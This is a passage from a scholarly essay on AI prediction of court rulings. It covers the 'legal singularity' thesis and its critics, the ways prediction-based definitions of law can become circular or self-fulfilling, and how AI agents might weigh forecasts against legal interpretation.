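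The most drastic measure is to stop publishing dissents. The EU's Court of Justice and France's highest administrative court publish no dissents, and Germany's constitutional court published none until 1971. Without dissents or recorded votes, a model cannot learn how each judge tends to decide. Stiglitz recognises that ending published dissents would be a dramatic step for the United States. It could also defeat his purpose of keeping the law open to change. A dissent shows lawyers that a rule is contested and often sets out the argument for replacing it. If justices who wanted to abandon a precedent could not say so publicly, lawyers would have less reason to bring a case that would let them do it.

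Stiglitz designed these measures to influence litigants, and his article does not examine judges' own use of AI. If judges do defer, making forecasts less accurate could do harm. At w = 0.5, a forecast that is off by ten points moves rulings by five points, and one that is off by twenty moves them by ten. Less information helps only if judges notice that the forecasts have got worse and give them less weight. Funders and lawyers who use forecasts have money at stake and may notice quickly. Judges have no comparable reason to track accuracy, and their deference moves rulings toward the forecast, which makes a poor forecast look more accurate than it is.

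A court worried about deference could ask judges to record a provisional decision before they see any forecast, and to note afterwards whether they changed it and why. If it also withheld forecasts from judges in a random sample of cases, it would have the comparison group that developers need to estimate m. Neither step would require hiding anything from the public, although no court can prevent its judges from reading about a prominent case in the news.

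## The legal singularity: the claim and the objections to it

Stiglitz wants courts to stay somewhat unpredictable, but Benjamin Alarie expects technology to remove practically all legal uncertainty and thinks people should welcome it. He named this end point the legal singularity in 2016. He and Abdi Aidid, a colleague at the University of Toronto, later turned the idea into a programme for reforming the law, which they defend against its critics in *The Legal Singularity* (Aidid and Alarie, 2023).

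### How the claim grew

Alarie's original argument extrapolated from two trends. *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (Deakin and Markou, 2020) quotes him predicting that this century will bring far more data about the world and more accurate ways of finding patterns in it. He expected sceptics to be right about the limits of legal AI until they were "inevitably, demonstrated empirically to be incorrect". He also expected the law to end up "beyond the complete understanding of any person". Because his prediction extends over the rest of the century, a decade of disappointing progress would be only weak evidence against it.

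Alarie also wrote a 2016 paper with Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon called "Regulation by Machine". They wanted to use machine learning to improve the regulation of human activity, according to Slaw's *Machines Regulating Humans* (2017), which reports on a talk Alarie gave about the paper. This is more ambitious than forecasting what a court will do under the existing rules, because a regulator can change the rules.

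The 2023 book combines both ambitions. Its opening defines the legal singularity as "a stable and complete legal order" that could resolve "practically all types of legal uncertainty in real time and on demand" (reproduced, with some scorn, in Simple Justice's *All Rise For Judge AI*, 2024). Aidid and Alarie also call this condition functional completeness, meaning that "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution" (quoted in Alschner's *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, 2023).

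Law that is "complete" in this sense could still change. *The Legal Singularity Book*, a blog post by the company Blue J about one chapter, explains that "complete" law covers people's questions adequately but is not "finished", and people would still have to campaign for legal changes and argue about what is just. Aidid and Alarie's slides for a talk, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, describe the completeness as "ongoing".

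Alarie and Aidid have both had a commercial interest in the legal singularity. Blue J's post *The Legal Singularity* introduces Alarie as the company's co-founder and chief executive and Aidid as its Legal Innovation Strategist. Blue J has promoted its tax chatbot as a step towards legal completeness.

### Microdirectives

An announcement from the University of Toronto Faculty of Law quotes the pair's claim that law will become "extraordinarily more complex in its specification" but "operationally vastly more knowable". Both could be true because the rules would be complex, but each person would see only the answer to their own question.

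Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit of 55, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule is easy to follow, but 55 may be too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road. A standard adapts to conditions, but a driver may not find out what it required until a court decides after a crash. Aidid and Alarie draw on Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett's idea of a "microdirective", which is meant to be as clear as a rule and as adaptable as a standard. Alschner's example is a speed limit that depends on each driver's experience.

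Suppose a legislature tells a road agency to keep accidents below a certain rate while letting traffic move as fast as possible. The agency's software distinguishes ten kinds of road, ten levels of traffic, ten kinds of weather and ten levels of driving experience. That could require 10,000 separate speed limits, which nobody could memorise, but each driver's dashboard would show only the limit that applied to her, such as 47 for a new driver on a wet motorway.

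In this example, the software has to predict accidents, not judges' decisions. Alschner notes that many of the book's examples are like this. Data about traffic are plentiful and easy to observe, while data about legal disputes are often missing or incomplete, so success with traffic is poor evidence that software can forecast rulings. The driver also knows that her limit is 47 because the legislature has given the number on her dashboard legal force, not because a forecast is reliable.

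### Uncertainty as a cause of injustice

In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Christopher Markou (2026) breaks the book's argument into four steps: legal uncertainty causes injustice, so removing it would be desirable, prediction can remove it, and the objections to the programme fail. Markou is one of the critics the book tries to answer, but Alschner, a much friendlier reader, describes the argument in similar terms.

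Aidid and Alarie begin with problems few lawyers would deny. Most people can't afford legal advice and can't understand the law without it. Alschner reports that the book compares legal advice to a "credence good", something whose quality the buyer can't judge. Vague law also favours people who can pay someone to exploit it.

Markou accepts that the existing system is slow, expensive and unequal, but he and Simon Deakin think law needs some uncertainty to adapt. Emily B. could win child support because no existing rule covered her claim and the court was free to make one. If a complete legal order had settled her claim instantly from the words of the statute, she might well have lost.

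Legal certainty also helps poor claimants less than the book's first step suggests. Suppose an employer owes a worker $3,000, the law is perfectly clear, and suing would cost her $5,000. The employer can refuse to pay because it knows she won't sue. She needs a cheaper way to enforce her claim, which a better forecast won't provide. Aidid and Alarie also want cheaper and faster decisions, but a court could provide those without making every question of law certain.

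### Weber on predictability and equality

Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, grants that the technology will work and asks what people would lose. He imagines software that can determine how the law applies to anyone in any situation. It is so complex that people can learn its answers only by running it, and no one can find out why it gives them.

Weber argues that people want predictable law for at least two reasons. Weak-form predictability, as he calls it, lets people plan their lives and avoid conflict because they know the rules. He traces this idea to Thomas Hobbes. Strong-form predictability, which he traces to John Locke, restrains the government. Officials who have to announce general rules in advance can't simply do as they please, and the public can demand reasons for the rules and object to them.

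Suppose a benefits agency's software rejects every applicant born in March. Applicants can predict the result perfectly, so the system has weak-form predictability. But if the agency can't explain the rule and nobody can challenge it, the system lacks the strong form. Weber thinks supporters of the singularity care only about the weak form.

According to Markou, Aidid and Alarie reply that the predictability Weber wants to protect has never existed. Studies show that ordinary people, jurors and even lawyers struggle to say what the law is. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the law is clear to people now, but it doesn't address Weber's concern about reasons. A person who can't work out what the law is today can still appeal and make a judge explain the decision.

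Weber's objection depends on the software being a black box. A legislature could require published reasons and a right of appeal to a human judge. The published reasons might not be what produced the answer, but Holmes suspected the same of judges' opinions. These safeguards would remove much of Weber's objection, although people who appealed would no longer get the "instantaneous" resolution that the book promises.

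He also worries about universality, the principle that the law should apply to everyone. Software trained on past rulings would learn any bias in them. It might predict that a Black victim of police misconduct would lose a lawsuit that a white victim in the same position would win. A researcher who discovered this today would have found an injustice for courts to correct, but in the system Weber imagines, it would be the official answer. Employers could also look up how much they could discriminate without being held liable.

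Weber's deeper fear is that data analysis treats people as collections of unique data points, so the idea that citizens share the same rights may stop making sense. Markou reports the book's reply that law already treats people differently, for example in taxation and standards of care. This answers the worry fairly well, because a speed limit based on a driver's experience can use the same formula for everyone, as income tax does. Rousseau, whom Weber quotes in defence of universality, accepted that a law could create privileges as long as it didn't give them to anyone by name.

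The reply doesn't solve the problem of biased rulings. If courts are biased against Black claimants, the most accurate forecast of a Black claimant's case has to include that bias, so it can't be a just answer. The book's definition requires resolutions to be just, and better prediction of what courts do cannot make them so.

### Judgment, text and changing categories

Blue J's *The Legal Singularity book*, a post about the chapter on critics, says that Aidid and Alarie divide objections into two categories. The first comes from defenders of the rule of law, whom Weber represents. The second comes from critics who, as the book presents them, accuse computational law of reductionism, or leaving out something essential about legal reasoning.

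The chapter's reply to that charge is aimed mainly at Frank Pasquale. According to Markou, Aidid and Alarie take him to argue that legal judgment depends on context and subtext that a computer can't reproduce. Pasquale also describes lawyers as members of a shared vocation rather than sellers of a service. Aidid and Alarie call this elitist because it treats judges and lawyers as expert decoders and gives everyone else a minor part. They cite Charlotte Alexander's research, including work on lawsuits over whether workers are employees or independent contractors, as evidence that human legal reasoning produces predictable injustices, especially for women and people of colour.

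That evidence is a reason not to idealise human judgment, but also to distrust a model trained on the same judges' rulings. Even if the legal profession is elitist, it may be right that some facts about a case never make it into the data.

Mireille Hildebrandt bases her objection on the fact that law consists of text. In Markou's summary of her view, natural language is ambiguous and legal concepts are open-textured, so people can interpret a rule in several ways and contest how an official applies it. She sees this openness as a source of legal certainty, which depends on "the need to interpret, the ability to contest and the concomitant need to decide". She criticises law written as computer code for "Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past", a phrase from one of her titles.

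In the Perplexity case, the company could argue about what the word "access" meant, which is the kind of argument she is defending. If Congress had instead enacted code that automatically attributed every request from an AI assistant to the assistant's maker, Perplexity would have had no word to argue about and could only have tried to persuade Congress to change the code. Her objection is therefore strongest against microdirectives that a computer enforces. It is weaker against software that forecasts how courts will read an ordinary statute, because lawyers can still argue about the text.

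Deakin and Markou object that courts change legal categories by applying them. A programmer can check software that recognises cats against real cats, but she has to check software that recognises "employees" in the legal sense against past rulings, and the next ruling may change who counts as an employee. Markou contrasts two processes in law, which he and Deakin name after machine learning terms. "Backpropagation" means correcting past errors, as appeal courts do, and software can plausibly model it. "Forward-propagation" means extending an old concept to new facts in a way that may break with precedent, which Deakin and Markou think machine learning can't do.

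Markou supports the argument with Reuben Binns's 2020 observation that in machine learning "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". Suppose workers have lost 200 similar cases and the highest court then rules for a worker. A lawyer would know that the old cases no longer matter, but a simple statistical model trained on all 201 would give the next worker about a 0.5% chance of winning.

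This is outdated as a claim about what software can do. A current language model can read the new ruling and apply it without retraining, and it can suggest how to extend a concept to a new product. But Deakin and Markou are right that courts don't have to accept a model's answer, however well it extends "access" to a shopping assistant.

Aidid and Alarie reply to these critics that computational law uses "the same building blocks as traditional legal reasoning", namely established rules and established facts. But the meaning of "access" was not an established rule when Amazon sued Perplexity. Their argument leaves out the stage at which courts establish the rules.

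### Markou's "engineered autopoiesis"

In his 2026 paper, Markou makes an objection that would hold even if AI could do everything a lawyer does. He relies on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law as "autopoietic", or self-producing, meaning that legal acts produce further legal acts. For example, a judgment has legal force because earlier laws gave the court its powers, and lawyers later cite it in new disputes.

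Luhmann used several terms to describe how this works:

- The code is the distinction between legal and illegal, which every legal decision applies.
- Programmes are the rules and doctrines that tell a court which side of the code a case falls on. Lawyers and judges keep revising them through argument.
- Operational closure means that only the legal system can decide what is legal. A scientific discovery doesn't change the law by itself.
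- Structural coupling is the way outside events get into the system. For example, a scientist can give expert evidence, which a court then considers under its own rules.

Luhmann also distinguished between cognitive expectations, which people revise when events contradict them, and normative expectations, which they keep. If you expect sun and it rains, you change your expectation, but if someone steals your bicycle, you don't conclude that theft is now allowed. Law maintains normative expectations even when people violate them, and uses slow procedures such as appeals to decide when a norm should change. Markou fears that software which constantly updates its directives would treat violations as just more data.

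He uses "engineered autopoiesis" to mean a system that still uses the language of rules, facts and reasons but leaves computers to produce and revise the law. Human discretion would move to the people who choose the data, set the thresholds and decide what counts as an exception. Courts are used to reviewing an official's decision but are poorly equipped to review these technical choices.

Markou lists Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used to recover welfare payments, among the cases that show the problem. It often assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly throughout the year. If a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the software would average her income to $1,000 a fortnight and conclude that she had been working during the months when she rightly claimed benefits. The decisive legal mistake was the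 averaging, which happened before any official looked at her case.

Markou wants legal systems to preserve "structured friction", which includes time to respond, a duty to give reasons and a real chance to appeal. He proposes a "right to a second system". If software rejects someone's claim, a different institution using a different system should hear the appeal, because running the same model again would repeat the result.

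Markou's point about discretion is persuasive, and making the software more accurate would not address it. His conclusion that the singularity would be "no longer law" is less convincing because it depends on Luhmann's account of what law is. Markou admits that someone could agree with his description and still prefer the new system. A worker who has waited three years for her wages might prefer it. To persuade her otherwise, he would need evidence about which kinds of delay help courts correct mistakes and which only keep people waiting.

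It is also unclear how much of this system Aidid and Alarie propose. Alschner finds that their book gives few specifics, although they speculate that a network of automated systems and human contributors could make millions of decisions and replace today's judiciary. In an interview summarised by 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, they say humans should remain involved for a significant period to audit the machines' decisions. Markou's criticism applies fully to the speculation about replacing the judiciary but only partly to the more cautious version with human auditors.

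### Predictability and determinacy

Alschner objects that legal completeness does not follow from prediction. Lawyers offer "soft" predictability, which is their best estimate of what a court will do. The singularity is supposed to bring "hard" predictability, or certainty. But machine learning produces probabilities, so it too provides only the soft kind. His example is a model that classifies workers correctly in four cases out of five.

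Higher accuracy would narrow that gap, but it would not show that the law had become complete, because software can make rulings more predictable without making the law more determinate. A question of law is predictable if people can forecast the ruling by any means, and determinate if legal reasons alone fix one correct answer.

In Stiglitz's test on the Supreme Court, his model did best in June 2025, when it got about 90 per cent of the cases right. The justices usually leave their most divisive cases until June, and one might expect those to be the hardest to forecast. Stiglitz attributes the model's success largely to ideological voting. If six justices reliably vote one way on a subject and three the other, a forecaster can pick the winner without working out which side has the better legal argument.

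The June figure comes from a fraction of a 56-case test, so another term might look different. Ideological voting also doesn't prove that the law left the answer open. One group of justices may have read the law correctly and the other incorrectly, or their ideologies may include sincere beliefs about how to interpret a statute. The model would have scored just as well in either situation, so its accuracy can't show whether legal reasons settled those cases.

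H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty at the edges of general words. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it applies to roller skates. Suppose the local judge loves skating and always acquits skaters. A forecaster who knows this will be right every time. If a stricter judge takes over, the forecast will change from acquittal to conviction, although the rule and every argument about it stay the same.

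Conversely, rulings can be hard to predict even when the law has a clear answer, because judges make mistakes, as some did in Posner's choice-of-law experiment. The table combines the two distinctions.

| | Ruling is easy to predict | Ruling is hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal reasons settle the question** | A driver did 80 where the limit was 55 | Judges make mistakes with complicated choice-of-law rules |
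| **Legal reasons leave the question open** | The judge in the park case always acquits skaters | No one knows which judge will hear the skater's case |

AI could do a lot of good in the top right cell. A tool that helped judges apply complicated rules correctly would make their rulings more predictable and more faithful to the law. In the bottom row, a better forecast helps people anticipate a judge's choice, but the judge still has to make it.

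### What a perfect predictor would leave uncertain

Even if software could predict exactly how every judge would rule today on any set of facts, people would still disagree about the facts. Suppose a worker claims overtime for nights when she says she was on call. There is a 70 per cent chance that the law counts such nights as work and, independently, a 60 per cent chance that the court will believe she was on call, so her chance of winning is 42 per cent. If she learns from the software that such nights count as work, her chance rises to 60 per cent, but she still doesn't know whether the court will believe her.

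On average, knowing the law would reduce the squared error of the best forecast from 0.24 to 0.17, so less than a third of the uncertainty would disappear. Alschner notes that Aidid and Alarie themselves acknowledge that software may lack some legally relevant information. An employer could supply more of it by recording every worker's location at every minute. That would settle many overtime disputes, but workers might reasonably prefer the uncertainty to being tracked.

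In new situations, people also may not know which facts to give the software. A lawyer asking about Perplexity's assistant before the appeal might not have thought to mention which computer contacts Amazon, and even a perfect predictor could not have used a fact she left out. Simple Justice complains more bluntly that someone who dislikes the answer can ask the question differently.

Legislatures can also change the law after the software has made a prediction. Suppose a company plans to run a factory for 20 years, and each year there is a 3 per cent chance that the legislature will change an important rule. Even if the company knows today's law perfectly, there is only a 54 per cent chance that the rule will stay the same for all 20 years.

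Microdirectives could make this kind of uncertainty worse. A delivery firm planning next month's routes would not know what the speed limits would be, even though its drivers would always know the current one. Friedrich Hayek, whom Weber counts as a defender of weak-form predictability, wanted "rules fixed and announced beforehand" so that people could plan. Rules that change from minute to minute are hard to plan around, so the singularity could fail to provide even the kind of predictability that Weber says its supporters value.

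Finally, people disagree about what the law should aim for. Suppose 10,000 drivers a day use a ten-mile road. Raising the speed limit from 40 to 50 would save each of them three minutes, or 182,500 hours a year, and would cause one more death a year. Even if the software predicted both numbers exactly, they would not determine whether the time saved was worth a life. If legislators leave that choice to the software's developers, the speed limit will still be clear, but no elected official will have decided how much risk it allows.

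Aidid and Alarie could accept most of this, since they say that a complete legal order is not a finished one and that people would go on debating what is just. They would then be claiming that the law would answer practically every question at any given moment, while people argued about whether to change it. This claim is easier to defend, but it has much less of the appeal of a "stable" legal order.

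### A modest version and an ambitious one

The modest version of the thesis is that AI will greatly reduce legal uncertainty in repetitive fields, where courts apply settled rules to many similar disputes. This is plausible, because simple statistical methods already work well on such disputes. The tax doctrine for which Aidid and Alarie claim more than 90 per cent accuracy may be one of these fields. People without lawyers could also use language models to get a rough idea of their legal position. Alschner, writing when GPT-4 was new, thought this could do more for public understanding of the law than anything before it.

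Prediction is only one way to make the law more certain. Alschner is surprised that the book pays so little attention to "rules as code", in which a government writes a law so that a computer can carry it out. This can give definite answers to questions such as how much tax someone owes on a known income. It works only where lawmakers can state the rule precisely, but the same is true of many of the book's most attractive examples. The modest version of the claim could also undermine itself if better forecasts leave courts with fewer new cases to learn from.

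The ambitious version, that practically no legal uncertainty will remain anywhere, does not follow from the modest one. Progress on routine tax questions gives little reason to expect that software will settle disputed facts, choose between conflicting values or determine what words mean for products nobody has invented. Much more capable AI would not save the argument either, because Weber and Markou, who raise the strongest objections, already assume that the technology works.

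A government could still remove most uncertainty about the law by declaring the software's answers final, so that every question would be resolved immediately. But a long list of coin tosses, published in advance and declared final, would give people the same certainty. The software would be better than the coin tosses only if its answers were more just, and Aidid and Alarie would have to show that separately.

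## Whether law becomes circular when predictions define it

If a government declared a program's forecasts final, a judge who wanted to know the law would find only a prediction of what judges do. Critics call this circular, but they use the word for three different objections. The conceptual objection is that a judge can't discover the law by predicting her own ruling. The evidential objection is that a model will look accurate if its developers train and test it on outcomes it helped to cause. The normative objection is that people may treat a forecast as justified just because everyone followed it.

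A forecast can be open to one of these objections but not the others. A tax adviser makes no conceptual mistake by predicting a court's ruling, but if her clients abandon every plan she warns against, nobody will find out whether her warnings were right.

### The judge who predicts herself

Suppose a judge has to decide whether nights spent on call count as work, and no higher court has ruled on the point. If law is only a prophecy of what courts will do, she should find the law by predicting what her own court will do. But any ruling she predicts will come true if she adopts it, so the prediction can't help her choose. She could instead predict which arguments will convince her, but to do that she has to read the statute and think about the arguments, which is how judges decide cases anyway.

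Judges sometimes seem to forecast their own rulings. For example, a judge considering a preliminary injunction estimates who will win a case she may later decide herself. But she does this by weighing the legal arguments she has heard so far, not by studying her past rulings.

H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal rule cannot be only a prediction of what judges will do. A judge who punishes someone for breaking a rule treats the rule as her reason for punishing him. If the rule only predicted that she would probably punish him, it would not give her that reason.

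Hart adds a second argument in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the same book, by comparing a court to the scorer in a game. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, a player who says "that was a goal" is still applying the rule, and so is the scorer. When the scorer makes a mistake, the ruling stands, but it is still a mistake. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, nobody could call him wrong, and they would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

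On Hart's view, the US Supreme Court's rulings can be final and still be wrong, despite Justice Robert Jackson's 1953 joke that the justices are "infallible only because we are final". *Plessy v. Ferguson* was the final word on segregation for more than half a century, and throughout that time lawyers could say that the justices had got the Constitution wrong. If law were only a forecast of rulings, those lawyers could have meant at most that a court would soon change its mind, which would have been false in 1900.

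Hart thought that rules leave some questions open. In his example of a park that bans vehicles, the people who wrote the ban may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. Whoever applies the ban to the toy has to choose between quiet and the child's pleasure. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that he accepted that judges have some discretion and denied only that it turns adjudication into scorer's discretion. In the on-call case, the statute may leave the judge a real choice. Hart's point about mistakes then has less force, because there may be no settled answer for her to miss. But a forecast of her own choice still gives her no reason to make it.

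The usual defence of Holmes is that he was speaking to people who would advise clients. He opens his address by telling students they are learning what they will need "to appear before judges" or to keep people out of court. When he turns to judges, he complains that they have neglected their duty to weigh "considerations of social advantage", and he does not tell them to predict anything.

This defence answers most of the conceptual objection, because the adviser and the court are different people. But the objection still applies to Holmes's statement that a legal duty "is nothing but a prediction", because that statement is about duties in general, whoever is asking.

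Like the adviser, an AI purchasing agent can rely on a forecast of how a court would rule, and its reasoning is not circular as long as the court does not decide by consulting the same forecast.

### Lower courts that predict higher ones

A lower-court judge decides cases, but because a higher court can reverse her, she can predict a ruling that isn't her own. US federal judges do this routinely. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal court hearing a dispute between citizens of different states has normally had to apply state law. When the state's rulings are inconclusive, the court predicts how the state's highest court would rule. Lawyers call this an "Erie guess", and O'Keefe and colleagues compare an AI agent's forecasts to it.

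The practice has produced some bad results. After Elvis Presley died in 1977, companies fought over whether the right to profit from his name and image had ended at his death. Tennessee law governed the question, and no Tennessee appeals court had answered it. In 1980 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, decided that the right ended at death. A year later the Second Circuit, in New York, deferred to the Sixth Circuit on the same question. In 1987 a Tennessee appeals court held that the right survives death.

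The Second Circuit's ruling made it look as though two federal courts had reached the same conclusion, when one had largely copied the other. AI agents could repeat this on a far larger scale if each treated the others' forecasts as support for its own.

An Erie guess can also last a long time. Later panels of the same federal court usually follow the first guess until state law changes, and state courts can't correct it unless a suitable case reaches them. That may take years for consumer contract disputes, which Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler found have mostly moved to federal court. Several federal appeals courts tell claimants not to expect a federal judge to recognize new kinds of state-law claims. A claim like Emily B.'s would therefore have had a better chance in a state court.

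When state law is unclear, the best remedy is for the federal court to ask the state's highest court instead of guessing. Almost every state allows this through a procedure called certification, but it takes time, and the state court may decline to answer. Private AI agents have no such procedure, although landlords could seek a declaratory judgment on the rental fee, which is similar.

Federal courts are not allowed to predict in the same way when the precedent comes from the US Supreme Court. In 1989 the justices told lower courts to follow any precedent that directly controls a case, even if later decisions have undermined its reasoning, and to let the Supreme Court decide whether to overrule it. In *State Oil v. Khan* (1997), the appeals court applied a 1968 precedent that barred suppliers from setting a maximum resale price, although it thought the precedent was bad and likely to be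 overruled. The Supreme Court unanimously overruled the precedent, but said the appeals court had been right to follow it.

An AI agent advising the oil company in 1996 would have needed to know which court's ruling to predict. From a forecast of the appeals court's ruling, it would have concluded that the price cap was illegal, but from a forecast of the Supreme Court's, it would probably have concluded that the cap was legal. The prediction standard is incomplete until someone chooses the court. An agent that always predicts the highest court's ruling may ignore rules that still bind everyone else, while one that predicts the nearest court's will obey even rules that are about to be overturned.

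Defining law by predictions of court rulings is not circular as long as the highest court decides cases on legal grounds. That court has no higher court to predict, so if its judges also took their answers from the forecast, there would be no independent rulings to forecast.

### When every prediction comes true

Suppose software predicts the winner of each of 1,000 overtime claims, and every judge rules as predicted. If p is the share of claims it predicts workers will win, workers win exactly that share, so R(p) = p. The predictions are all correct and perfectly calibrated, no matter how the software picks the winners.

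The table compares three programs. If judges decided alone, workers would win 60 per cent of these claims. One program matches the decision judges would have made alone in 90 per cent of cases, one tosses a coin for each claim, and one always predicts that the employer will win.

| Program | Accuracy if judges ignore it | If they follow it in 95% of claims | If they always follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
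| Good model | 90% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Always the employer | 40% | 97% | 100% |

In the last column, nobody could tell from the rulings which program was good at employment law. At 95 per cent deference, the only evidence is in the 50 claims that judges decided for themselves. The good model would get about 45 of those right, the coin 25 and the third program 20. A developer who knew which 50 they were could easily spot the bad programs, but one who looked only at overall accuracy would think all three were excellent.

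Probability forecasts can lead to the same result. Suppose each judge looks only at the forecast and rules for the worker if it exceeds her personal threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecast of 0.6 makes 60 per cent of judges rule for the worker, so again R(p) = p. The company then retrains on 100 rulings by randomly assigned judges. Workers might by chance win 57 or 64 of them, which makes the new forecast 0.57 or 0.64, and the judges then follow that. Because nothing pulls the forecast back towards 0.6, it drifts until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. This takes around 135 rounds on average. Starting from 0.6, sampling error would eventually lead to every worker winning (a 60 per cent chance) or every worker losing (a 40 per cent chance).

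More elaborate statistical tests would not reveal the problem. Perdomo considers tests that multiply the forecast's error, y − p, by some function of the forecast and the facts of the case, and check whether the average is close to zero. Such a test can show, for example, whether forecasts are too low for women or for claims with good evidence. But if the probability of winning is always p, whatever the facts, the average is zero for every such test. He notes that someone looking at such data might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence on events.

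### Whether the limiting case could happen

R(p) would equal p exactly only if every judge, including those who hear appeals, relied solely on the forecast. Current evidence suggests this is unlikely, since judges in Kentucky and Virginia did not defer fully even to risk scores. If judges gave slight weight to the merits, results would slowly drift back towards what the judges would have decided without the forecast.

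A similar problem can arise without deference if the cases that would contradict the forecast are dropped. Suppose the software predicts that workers will lose 400 of the 1,000 claims, and it is wrong about 100 of those. If all 400 workers believe the prediction and give up, no ruling will reveal the 100 mistakes, and the software may look very accurate because it can be checked only on the other 600 claims.

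Even a few lawsuits from the discouraged workers would reveal the problem. If one in 20 sued, courts would hear 20 claims that the software had predicted would fail, and workers would win about five. Those wins would alarm any attentive developer, provided the workers who sued were typical of the rest.

This seems much more likely than complete deference, because it doesn't require any judge to act improperly. It could happen in disputes over small sums, where contracts require private arbitration, or where most of the people affected use agents that run on the same model. It is unlikely across all areas of law, because unions, government agencies and people without lawyers still bring some cases with poor odds.

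To avoid this circularity, a developer needs evidence unaffected by the forecasts. Lawyers could read a sample of abandoned claims without seeing the forecasts and judge who should have won, as medical experts did with the malpractice files in Studdert and Mello's study. The lawyers would sometimes be wrong, but the forecasts would not have influenced their judgments.

### When following a forecast seems to justify it

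Suppose for ten years every landlord has obeyed a forecast that a $50 renewal fee is unlawful. A tenant's lawyer then argues that the fee must be unlawful because everybody knows landlords can't charge it. By itself, the landlords' obedience shows only that they believed the forecast, not that the statute bans the fee or that banning it would be a good idea.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart argues that lawmakers know too little about the future to have settled aims for every situation. They have not decided how much quiet to sacrifice for the toy car until somebody has to consider it. Fixing the answer beforehand settles "in advance, but also in the dark" a question that people can sensibly answer only when it comes up. Hart was criticising judges who freeze the meaning of words, but a forecast that everyone obeys has much the same effect, because it settles the question of the fee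 even though no judge or legislator has considered what the fee is for.

Sometimes, though, obedience does create a good reason. Hart observes that it doesn't matter which side of the road a rule prescribes, as long as there is a rule. Suppose software predicts that courts will accept notice by email, and a whole industry starts sending notices that way. A judge who might otherwise have insisted on paper would have good reason to accept email, since thousands of people have relied on it and would lose out if the court rejected it. The forecast would have helped create the reason for the ruling it predicted, but nobody would have much cause to complain.

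The on-call workers, by contrast, have relied on the forecast only in the sense that it persuaded them to give up, and their employers have gained at their expense. If a court counted the workers' silence as support for the employers' view, it would be treating the harm already done to the workers as a reason to let that harm continue.

A correct legal answer also does not settle whether anyone ought to obey it. Deakin and Markou quote Hart's warning that however much authority an official system has, "its demands must in the end be submitted to a moral scrutiny". They fear that this scrutiny would mean little if machines did the judging. They also discuss the law professor Eugene Volokh's test, under which he would accept an AI judge if it reliably wrote opinions that people found sound. His test avoids the worst circularity because readers assess the reasons instead of counting how often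 courts agree. But readers who have grown up with AI-written opinions might find them sound mainly because they are familiar.

### Dworkin and the best interpretation

The interpretation standard avoids the conceptual objection because it concerns what the law requires, not what a court will do. The best-known account of how to determine what the law requires is in *Law's Empire* (1986), by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He argues that a judge should look for principles that fit past statutes and rulings reasonably well. If several sets of principles fit, she should choose the one that puts the law in its best moral light. He compares judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of a single book. Each has to continue the story so far and should try to make it as good as possible.

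On this approach, a judge in the Perplexity case would first ask which readings of "access" fit the statute and *Power Ventures*. Both sides' readings arguably did. She would then ask which reading makes better sense of a law against hacking, and might give weight to the danger of turning ordinary shoppers into criminals. Other judges' likely votes would be irrelevant to her decision.

Dworkin thought that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, whereas Hart thought that judges sometimes have to create one. An AI agent may fail to find the right answer even if Dworkin is correct, but if Hart is correct, there will sometimes be several acceptable answers, and the agent will have to pick one without a judge's authority to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this when they say that an agent might find the law "genuinely indeterminate".

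Either way, somebody has to decide what counts as the best reading. Dworkin's method depends on moral and political judgments, about which reasonable people differ. When judges differ, litigants can appeal, and new judges eventually replace old ones. But if one company trains an agent that millions of people use, that company's view of what makes law morally attractive could govern all of them. A rule of interpretation, such as "follow the ordinary meaning of the words", would narrow the choice, but Hart points out that such rules also use general words, so people have to interpret them.

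In the US government, whose reading of the law an AI agent should follow is partly a question of constitutional power. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and usually leaves this to the Justice Department. An agent that followed its own reading might refuse an instruction that the department had approved. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring such agents would intrude on the president's authority, but they leave the question open. If the president's reading always prevailed, the agent would be a poor safeguard against a president who wanted to break the law.

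An interpreting agent at least gives people reasoning they can check. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues describe "argument graphs", which set out each step from the facts and rules to a conclusion. Researchers have built them for US trade secret law and for the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that judges often leave part of their real reasoning out of their opinions. This is a serious problem for a model that predicts judges' decisions, but less so for an interpreting agent, which needs arguments that a judge could defend in public.

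### Mixed rules for AI agents

A designer can combine prediction and interpretation by treating the forecast as evidence about the law that a strong enough legal argument can outweigh. Lawyers treat a respected colleague's opinion the same way. In February 2026, a purchasing agent using this rule would have given weight to the 70 per cent forecast in Amazon's favour, but it could still have ordered the paper if it found the argument about the word "whoever" strong enough.

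It is hard to specify how strong an argument must be to override the forecast. If the forecast nearly always prevails, the rule is effectively the prediction standard, but if it is easily overridden, an agent trying to finish its task can usually find an argument. O'Keefe and colleagues want some way to tell a good-faith reading from a rationalisation, and a vague balancing rule makes that harder. The agent may also count the same evidence twice. If its forecast and its own reading of the law both rest on *Power Ventures*, their agreement adds little.

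The agent could instead predict what a court would decide if nobody in it had seen a forecast. This partly achieves an ideal that Oesterheld and colleagues mention, a predictor that does not consider influencing the world. In the earlier example of partial deference, workers won 24 per cent of claims instead of 60 because judges relied heavily on a mistaken forecast. An agent using this rule would try to predict the 60 per cent figure.

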